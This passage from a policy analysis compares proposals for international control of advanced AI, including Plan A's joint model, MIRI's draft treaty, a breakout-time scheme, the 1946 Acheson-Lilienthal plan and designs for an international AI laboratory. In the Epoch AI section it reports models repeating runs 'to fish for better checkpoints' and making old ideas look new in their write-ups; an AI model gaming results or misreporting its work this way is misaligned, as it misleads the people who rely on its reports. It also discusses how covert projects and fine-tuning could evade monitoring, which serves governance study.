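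That estimate assumes the deal starts early. *Additional research for Plan A* says, in answer to a question, that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when an intelligence explosion is well under way, because the violator would start with better AI researchers. Chip wear might limit covert projects, though. A reader suggested that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and a covert project cut off from the factories couldn't easily replace them.

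### What happens to the extra chips if the deal collapses

The chips that keep covert projects behind would still exist if the agreement broke down, and they could then speed up an intelligence explosion. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 100 times as much as in 2033. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year with 2030's computing power would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

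The forbidden methods would add to the speed, because everyone would already have read about them, so a violator could apply them at once. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to attempt a violation. Davidson thinks a government that fears being beaten in a week has a strong motive to move first.

A speed-up of several hundred times is probably too high an estimate. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, and a project can't plan its next attempt until it has the results. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a year of research into about five weeks, leaving governments little time to negotiate. How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would have happened without it. Davidson grants that the added danger is small if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have been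 fatal anyway, but the danger is large if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion.

The authors knew of this problem before they published. Plan A addresses it mainly by letting each side destroy the other's new chips. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them coded messages. Each country stores as much computing power as it had before the deal, safe from attack, so that if the deal collapsed, both would return roughly to where they began.

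Davidson doubts this would work in practice. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its new model to another site. Destroying the data centres alone wouldn't be enough, because robot-run factories could soon replace them. Both governments would also have to be ready to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

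The victim of a violation might also decide not to strike, because the violator could destroy its data centres in return. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage a government from enforcing the deal. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in the scenario's 2040 it has about half as much computing power as the United States but only a tenth as much in storage. Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the strike without human approval, but that would mean trusting AI with an act of war while people were still working out whether they could trust it.

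Other critics also find the plan much better at checking hardware than at dealing with what people intend. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that the plan is only half a deal because it explains how governments would make computing power visible but not how they would make decisions. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement notes that the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. The plan has no comparable figure for how much forbidden research someone could hide inside permitted work.

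Another commenter imagines how the limits on new methods might fail without anyone openly breaking them. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper on making its model more pleasant to use, and academics gradually notice that the model has also become smarter. The paper is too vague for others to reproduce the method in full. By the time American regulators raise the issue, companies elsewhere have adopted similar methods, and no leader wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. A single joint project would be easier to supervise than dozens of companies, but its members would still need a way to decide which improvements were safe.

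### Fewer chips instead of more

Davidson would instead stop the growth in chips first and let methods improve slowly. If the agreement failed, much less hardware would be available for a race. Governments could also change course more easily, because adding chips later is simple, whereas few owners would agree to destroy valuable data centres. But better methods leak to covert projects. They may also produce models that reason in ways people can't read, while larger models built with familiar methods can write out their reasoning in ordinary language. Davidson proposes to limit the leaks with tighter security and software that runs well only on the permitted hardware.

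In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calls Davidson's criticism constructive and accepts that a version of Plan A could limit capabilities mainly by limiting compute. It says this version would be easier to enforce than its own. A consortium with a joint model would face a less stark choice between compute and algorithms at first, because it could gain an initial lead by pooling existing chips. To keep that lead, it would eventually need more chips, which would make a collapse more dangerous, or better methods, which a covert project might copy.

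In a reply to the AI Futures Project, a reader proposed a more drastic variant in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines inside, and break up the teams that know how to build more. If the agreement then failed, the reader expected that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. China's attempt to build its own advanced lithography machine gives some support to the lower figure. Another reader says the effort began around 2019 and cites a Reuters report that the government wants working chips from it by 2028.

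"AI 2040: Plan A" says that dismantling chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make covert projects more dangerous. A hidden site with 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage in a world full of permitted AI. If everyone else had dismantled their chips, the owner might spend the 2030s improving its methods and be close to automating AI research by 2040, with no stronger AI to oppose it.

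The reader who proposed the variant was less worried. This reader put the chance that spies would find a covert project above 70%, and thought that governments that had just blown up their own chip factories would probably bomb any project they found. A violator would also have to build robots, chip factories and drones before its AI could overpower anyone, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, much of that industry would already exist, and a covert project with a smarter model could try to take it over.

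## Lowering the ceiling instead, in MIRI's draft agreement and the breakout-time proposal

Governments could gain some of the same protection without destroying their chips if they kept existing models running, put nearly every chip under inspection and permitted only small training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of this kind, written for MIRI, that would put the United States and China in charge. An essay from September 2026 starts from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and sets the limit by how long a violator would need to reach something dangerous. Both proposals would permit less AI as training methods improve, unlike the joint-model scheme, which would permit more.

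### What MIRI's agreement forbids

MIRI's draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Scher and colleagues expect models trained below that level with 2025 methods to be harmless, and they wanted the limit to leave some room for better methods. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

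For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first show inspectors its training code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing and check that it uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission, and regulators can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model. Without this limit, developers could keep improving existing large models.

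Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Within 120 days, each country has to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared site and register its chips. It then updates the register every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Owners keep their chips and can still run permitted models on them. Gathering the chips in declared sites makes them easier to monitor and, as a last resort, to bomb.

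New chips go straight from monitored factories to declared sites. The United States and China can also cap yearly production so that no country stockpiles chips for a later race.

### Why inspectors would have to count chips

About 80 H100s running at 40% of peak performance can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would cost roughly $2.5 million at 2025 prices, draw about 80 kilowatts and fit in a shipping container. A site with 10,000 H100s, the working detection floor, could finish the same run in three days. Scher and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the chips reach half of peak performance and use a less precise number format in which an H100 works twice as fast. They calculate that 16 chips would need two years, so about 32 could do it in one.

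Satellites won't detect a site that small. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their plan therefore tracks the chips. Governments can require owners to report every cluster above the limit, compare the reports with distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and have the police look for missing chips. Scher and colleagues also considered starting with the largest sites and working down, but that would give states more time to hide the small ones.

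A complete count of chips is unlikely. About a million might remain untraced after a search of public data, and they could fill 12,500 sites of 80 chips each. But even an incomplete count lowers F, the computation that a hidden project can perform in a year, in the formula t = ln(C / F) / ln g. A joint model instead raises C, the compute of the model that a violator has to match. Lowering F also delays capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, which a larger joint model does not delay.

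The table shows the formula's results for hidden projects of different sizes. Each cell gives two figures, the first for methods improving threefold a year and the second for sixfold.

| H100s in the hidden project | Wait to match a model of 10^26 FLOP | Wait to reach a danger at 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 4.0 or 2.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.9 or 1.2 years | 6.1 or 3.7 years |
| 80 | 4.2 or 2.6 years | 8.4 or 5.1 years |
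| 16 | 5.7 or 3.5 years | 9.8 or 6.0 years |

Cutting the hidden project from 10,000 chips to 1,000 adds as much breakout time as making the joint model ten times larger. Cutting it to 16 chips adds nearly three times as much, but a violator could undo these gains by combining many small sites. The treaty forbids owners from networking their small clusters and bans research into training across scattered hardware, but Rahman finds that existing methods might make such training possible.

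### Checking a ban on research

Even a project with 16 H100s would catch up with today's frontier within six years if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues accept that, at that rate, any tolerable inspection regime would last only a few years. Methods can also improve suddenly, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The treaty allows anyone to keep 11 H100s unmonitored, and another invention of that size would let those 11 do as much in a year as 80 H100s can now.

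The treaty therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, alternatives to machine learning, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. A technical body decides which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, is not restricted.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that a rival obeys such a ban. Scher collects 28 mechanisms, sorts them into four groups and ranks each group by informally weighing benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. Five of the 28, including public warnings by national leaders against secret projects, aren't verification in the usual sense.

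| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Research needs few chips and leaves little to see |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of their code | Inspectors must know that the review covers all the code and that nobody has fooled the AI |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | It covers only monitored chips |
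| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing models that can do AI research | Nobody can reliably show that a model lacks an ability |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to expose covert projects. As a precedent, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. For organisations that inspectors already know about, Scher prefers software that reads code and AI conversations and passes only suspicious cases to a person. Lie detection, on which Plan A places some hope, ranks seventh of the eight mechanisms against covert projects.

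Scher also rates reviewing permitted training runs favourably. A covert project might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large data centre to make full use of it. Inspectors would be checking the largest data centres, and an unpublished method would stand out.

Inspectors also need a way into suspected sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though no member has ever demanded one. MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to open a site. But the United States and China must both agree to the inspection first, so either could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

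Scher is unsure how easy verification would be and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, which is half the number the treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Still, most people obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress also fell to a tenth of its earlier rate, every wait in the table of hidden projects would be ten times longer. Progress might slow less, because a cheating state would probably keep its best researchers at work.

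Whistleblowers will be less useful once AI systems can do a secret project's research. In the conference version of the treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still judge that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that more capable AI could weaken it.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The September 2026 essay proposes an agreement designed around this problem. Its author wrote it quickly, ahead of a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and admits leaving some details open.

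The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment so that, if Iran broke its commitments, it would still need at least a year to get a bomb. This interval, called the breakout time, was meant to let other governments notice and respond. The breakout-time proposal would set the AI limit in the same way. Regulators would first define a dangerous AI system as one that can improve itself without human help or one that can help someone carry out a biological attack. They would then set the permitted level far enough below either capability that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach it.

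The margin is long because any estimate of it could be badly wrong. If a planned three years turned out to be one, slow institutions would still have some time to act. They might not have enough if a planned one year turned out to be four months.

Today's frontier models are already too capable by that standard. The author thinks AI is one to two years away from fully improving itself, and would destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Regulators could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips. The author supposes, for instance, that permitting GPT-6 might be about as safe as permitting the weaker Fable 5 with twice as many chips per owner.

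The permitted level would also fall when methods improved. Suppose regulators allow a "Model 8" that is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone then leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The author says the regulators should strongly consider destroying Model 8's weights and going back to Model 7. If someone published the weights of a forbidden model, the regulators would instead cut the number of chips each owner may hold.

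The report's formula gives a rough estimate of the time lost to such leaks. If methods normally improve threefold a year, a 20% gain brings the danger about two months closer, and regulators could compensate without much hurry. A gain as large as the transformer's would remove 1.8 years at once, which is most of a two-year margin.

The author points out an important limit to the comparison with uranium. A strong AI model can help researchers build a stronger one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the rest. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should therefore take less time than the fifth before it, and a violator who starts from a stronger permitted model will cover the remaining distance faster.

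### Whether stronger models speed up their successors

If the author is right, a joint model could shorten the delay it was meant to create. The earlier estimates treated g, the yearly gain from better methods, as fixed. If the joint model doubled the pace of research, methods would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and every wait would halve. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach a danger threshold of 10^28 FLOP in 2.0 years instead of 4.0. To stay two years ahead of that site, the consortium would have to train the joint model with 81 times the site's yearly computation instead of nine times.

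Since every party can use the joint model, a violator would have the same help with research from the model as everyone else, but few hidden chips to run it on.

AI systems already do a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development.

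The Decoder reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, handled the post-training of a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR, an outside testing group, also find that models are getting better at AI R&D, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

None of this measures g, because agents can save researchers many hours without inventing anything that lets a model train on less computation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of invention run by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to find a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from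 its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper.

Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, and seems to have got even that by copying earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also made old or useless ideas look new.

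The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out remain difficult for AI.

The test covers only one invention, but it suggests that current models would save labour for a covert project without replacing its best researchers. A doubling of the pace is therefore a possibility to plan for, but no one has measured it. This makes the argument fairly weak against a joint model slightly above today's frontier, but it is stronger against later, larger models because OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and an agreement would have to last for years.

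If models do learn to invent training methods, MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips won't stop them from trying. Sixteen H100s provide 3,000 chip-hours in about eight days, so a small lawful site could repeat an experiment of that size dozens of times a year. Running the AI researchers would take more chips, but not necessarily many.

A consortium could try to build a joint model that is bad at AI research. One rule Scher suggests would limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. Another mechanism would screen users' requests. But a model trained on so little code would be much less useful for ordinary programming, including fixing software flaws, and a low test score wouldn't prove that the model lacked the ability to do AI research.

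### Models that governments can't take back

A lower ceiling doesn't remove models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. The breakout-time proposal accepts that a violator could always start from the best published model, which it estimates is six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

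Destroying closed weights can therefore add only about half a year to the breakout time. If the frontier is one to two years from danger, as the author believes, the best published models are roughly one and a half to two and a half years away at the same pace of work. The lower end of that range falls short of the target of two to three years, so regulators would have to gain the rest by restricting chips and research. A covert project would have far fewer chips than the leading companies have now, which might slow it enough to make up the difference.

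MIRI's treaty deals with published models mainly by limiting post-training to 10^23 FLOP. But an unmonitored site with 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows, could reach that limit in about six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Training a forbidden model from scratch would take the same site two to five years, so the chip limit is a much weaker barrier to improving an old model. Scher and colleagues say regulators might have to lower the chip limit to eight, which would double all these times.

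Someone might also keep a hidden copy of closed weights despite an order to destroy them. A hidden copy of GPT-6 gives its owner little advantage while everyone else can use GPT-6. If the other parties went back to a weaker model, the same copy would put its owner ahead, and running it would take only a small cluster. A joint model makes old copies less valuable, but it also creates new weights that someone might steal.

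## The 1946 plan to put atomic development under one international authority

MIRI's treaty would leave AI development to countries and companies and send inspectors to watch them. In early 1946, a group of American advisers considered a similar arrangement for atomic energy and rejected it. They proposed instead that one international body do all the dangerous work, an early version of the idea behind a joint model.

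In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had just created a commission to bring atomic energy under control. To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

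### Why inspectors alone would fail

The consultants first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply. But a country making reactor fuel does almost everything that a bomb-maker does. It mines and refines uranium, then either separates out uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, or turns some of the uranium into plutonium in a reactor. So inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what its operators meant to do with the product.

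Inspection would take a lot of people. One estimate was that a single separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Other inspectors would keep track of scientists, and probably students too. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would want a job that was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith.

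Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind. If someone invented a new way to separate uranium, the inspectors wouldn't know what a factory using it looked like, and the inventor would have a strong reason not to tell them.

But the consultants thought rivalry was the biggest problem. If every country could lawfully build plants that it could later use to make weapons, each would fear its neighbours, and that fear would give it a reason to start a secret project.

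### An authority that runs the mines and plants

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the separation plants and large reactors. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors.

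This monopoly would make the inspectors' job much simpler. If anyone else opened a uranium mine or built a separation plant or large reactor, that would be a "red light" whatever its purpose. A country might camouflage one such site, but the consultants argued that a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would involve too many large and unusual undertakings to hide.

The plan relied on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. It also relied on a weaker assumption about geology, because rich deposits seemed to occur only under special conditions. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

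The authority would also do research, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of separation plants, but warned that no law of nature required it. They wanted the authority to be the first to discover any smaller design. Gas centrifuges later made it possible to build smaller plants that used much less power.

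Running the industry would also make inspection easier. The authority could choose processes that were easy to audit, and leave a deposit in the ground if the mine would be too hard to check. Its engineers would see what was happening at licensed reactors when they visited to give advice. If the authority suspected a secret site, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country for access.

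A country might still seize the authority's plants on its own soil, and United Nations guards could do little to stop it. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities of their own.

### The hope placed in denaturing

The line between safe and dangerous work depended partly on a technique called denaturing. The authority would mix uranium-235 or plutonium with another form of the same element, making it unsuitable for bombs but still usable as fuel. Countries could then run power reactors on denatured fuel, and about half of the world's atomic power could stay in national or private hands. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

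Less than two weeks after the plan became public, a group of bomb-project scientists that included Oppenheimer added cautions about denaturing. In a statement in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they wrote that a country would need one to three years to build plants that could reverse denaturing and to treat enough material for a significant number of bombs, but that it would be unwise to count on even one year if such plants might already exist. They also warned that some denatured material could still make a weaker bomb. According to Wu, nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice 25 years later.

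The plan could have worked without it, since the consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change. But the authority would have had to run more of the reactors itself or inspect national ones more closely, and the plan was meant to avoid close inspection.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the idea of an authority that leads the world in atomic knowledge, but added penalties, agreed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The five great powers would not be able to use their Security Council veto to block these penalties. Baruch's main reason for removing the veto was the need to act quickly, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had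 prepared in secret.

Baruch also softened the rule on mines. Mining executives had lobbied against international ownership, and a mining engineer on Baruch's team doubted that it would work. Baruch proposed instead that the authority have "dominion" over uranium, in a form that would vary by deposit. Some national mines would then be lawful, so inspectors would again have to check them and could no longer treat every national mine as a violation.

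The authority would take over in stages, and the United States would release its secrets in step. Acheson's committee outlined this order:

| Stage | What the authority takes on | What the United States discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Nothing yet | Enough theory to judge the plan |
| Founding of the authority | Uranium and thorium | Most other scientific knowledge |
| Industrial production | Separation plants and large reactors | Practical know-how |
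| Last stage | Research on explosives | How to build a bomb |

The committee thought the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. It did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said this would happen once the controls were working and the punishments were in place. If the plan collapsed before then, the United States would still be ahead. Other countries would have to admit the authority's geologists early, but they would wait several years for power reactors because the authority first had to produce the fuel.

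### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out supervision separately. The United States would have given up its whole advantage in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the United States kept its bombs. The United States carried out a nuclear test 17 days after Baruch spoke, as *The Beginnings of the Cold War* points out.

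Gromyko also objected to international ownership, which he called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would interfere in a country's internal affairs, and to inspection, which he said conflicted with national sovereignty. Openness would also have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States. Wu quotes a historian who argued that Soviet leaders kept foreigners out largely to hide how weak the war had left the country.

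The Soviet position shifted slightly in November 1946, when Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. These bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of December, the United Nations commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. An account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* understated the disagreement when it described the veto over punishments as the only major one. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet delegate had taken no part in discussing the draft, and Gromyko later rejected international ownership as well. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time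 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Better terms probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later felt certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Wu also faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Some of them may have thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb, while the scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant correctly predicted three or four.

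Because the authority never existed, its failure to win agreement tells us little about whether joint work would have made cheating easier to detect.

### What a joint AI model could borrow

The monopoly carries over fairly well. If only the consortium may train above the limit, any other training run of that size is a violation, whatever its purpose. Under Plan A, by contrast, inspectors have to look for forbidden methods inside permitted work. Finding a large data centre would still be weaker evidence of a violation than finding uranium work would have been in 1946, when uranium had few commercial uses, because the data centre may be running permitted models for customers. An undeclared site would be a clear violation, but inspectors would have to check what the chips in declared data centres were doing.

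The argument for inspectors who work at the frontier also applies to AI. If inspectors believe that training methods improve threefold a year when the true rate is sixfold, they will expect a hidden site with 10,000 H100s to take 1.9 years to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, when it would actually take 1.2. A consortium that trains frontier models is more likely to notice this mistake.

However, the joint project's methods could leak to a covert AI project, which could use them on chips it already had. The consultants in 1946 faced a milder version of this problem, because a rival who learned American theory still had to build mines and plants.

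The 1946 plan offers much less support for making the joint model larger. The authority was supposed to know more than a violator, but nothing it did would have made a secret bomb programme bigger. A larger joint model helps mainly when the danger comes from a violator being ahead, whereas a small bomb is dangerous even if someone else has a larger one.

The authority would also have started at an earlier stage of its technology than a compute freeze would. As far as American officials knew, no rival had a working separation plant, so a violator would have had to start by mining uranium. Under a compute freeze, a covert project that obtained enough untraced chips could go straight to training.

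Spreading facilities among the members would protect the consortium's data centres much as it would have protected the authority's plants. If a country seized the data centres on its soil, the others would still have theirs. Spreading them out wouldn't protect the model's weights, because a thief can copy them without occupying a building, and the owners may never find out. Baruch hoped for up to 12 months between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb, but a stolen model could be running the same day, and the thief could remove its restrictions or train it further.

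The consortium might hope to prevent this by training the model to refuse dangerous requests before giving members the weights. That would be a kind of denaturing, though probably a weaker one. Fine-tuning might undo it. Even if that took 1% of the compute used to train a 10^27 FLOP model, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need only about a month. The scientists of 1946 thought denaturing would take one to three years to reverse, and they still warned against relying on it.

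A joint model might make the order of concessions easier to agree on, because a country that opened its data centres could start using the model as soon as it was ready. But the leading country would have to share some of its training methods early, and couldn't take them back if the agreement failed.

The consultants' plan for fuel may be a better guide than denaturing. The authority would have owned the fuel and leased it to reactor operators. A consortium could likewise keep the weights and let members use the model remotely, but members would then depend on whoever controlled the weights. Modern proposals for an international AI laboratory also have to resolve this issue.

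## Proposals for an international AI laboratory, and who would control the joint model

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for an international AI laboratory. Each specifies, at least in part, who would control a joint model, though none was meant to make cheating on a compute freeze easier to detect. The designs differ on who may train the largest models, who votes, who holds the weights and who may use the result. Hardly any cover what happens when a member leaves.

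### A single laboratory above a global cap

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the design closest to a freeze. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit MIRI later chose. The laboratory would be heavily guarded, cut off from the internet, and located in a neutral country such as Singapore.

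Any country could join the ban and share in the benefits, but only vetted scientists would see the most advanced research. MAGIC would screen its findings before sharing them with other researchers, even those from member countries, because a technique that improves small, safe models might also make the largest ones far more capable. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medicines. General-purpose models would come later, if MAGIC could show that people could control them.

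Members would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), adds a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency. It also specifies that MAGIC itself would set the cap and change it as methods improve. Neither paper explains how members would vote or leave.

MAGIC would include the right countries, since both papers want the United States and China to take part, but it wouldn't keep hidden sites behind as a joint model does. Its first models would only match existing ones, and it would build stronger ones only after proving that they would be safe. Hidden sites could catch up with a joint model after a year or two, however, and the consortium would then need a successor, whether or not anyone had proved that it would be safe. If MAGIC stopped and waited for a breakthrough,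 as Hausenloy and colleagues want, its members could only keep lowering the cap. Meanwhile, they would have no joint model to use, so a government that secretly exceeded the cap might have the best AI in operation.

### An American-led project that leaves China until last

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, and an international agency would check that they do. Countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell them to any state that fails the check. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would train the largest models together.

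Companies could still legally train rival models, but the joint project would have first access to each new generation of chips and might become the only buyer. Its computers would be in the United States, and the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first, but concedes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

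People in member countries might use the model remotely. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies, and inspectors would check that the recipients didn't copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes.

Belfield also argues that the larger the shared investment, the less likely it is that one participant is hiding a project of similar size, which resembles the case for a joint model. This is meant to reassure China, which would not be a participant. Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of espionage, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. Even then, China would get inspections and information but not membership. The reassurance would also fade, because better methods would eventually let a much smaller hidden project catch up.

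The project would create a new risk for a freeze by selling its old chips after upgrading to the next generation. If it sold a million chips and 1% went missing, a covert project could use those 10,000 chips to fill a site of the smallest detectable size.

### Votes by investment, on the Intelsat model

Intelsat was an international organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats the organisation as evidence that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control. The United States could have built the network alone, but chose partners to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Members got free access to the technical data.

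Votes were based on each country's use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5% under the interim agreement. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. If members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the European members couldn't delay a launch indefinitely.

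Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an unfinished note with a draft treaty, adapts this system to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. All countries that keep to the rules would split 10%, and later members and investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six founders.

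This draft's figures are the closest to the joint model's. Outsiders would need permission to train above 10^27 FLOP, a threshold the organisation could change as methods improved. The organisation's own training runs would be three to ten times larger than they would otherwise have been. That lead equals 1.0 to 2.1 years of progress in methods if they improve threefold a year, or 0.6 to 1.3 years if they improve sixfold. But the proposal is meant to allow time to slow down at dangerous moments on the way to superintelligence, and Forethought accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner.

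China could join but would have little say. Even if it bought all the shares on offer, it couldn't block a major decision alone, because the founders voting together would have 67% of the votes. The draft's list of major decisions also leaves out the size of the next training run and the threshold for outsiders. The United States could apparently decide both by itself, within a general safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes to pass.

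### A laboratory for the countries in between

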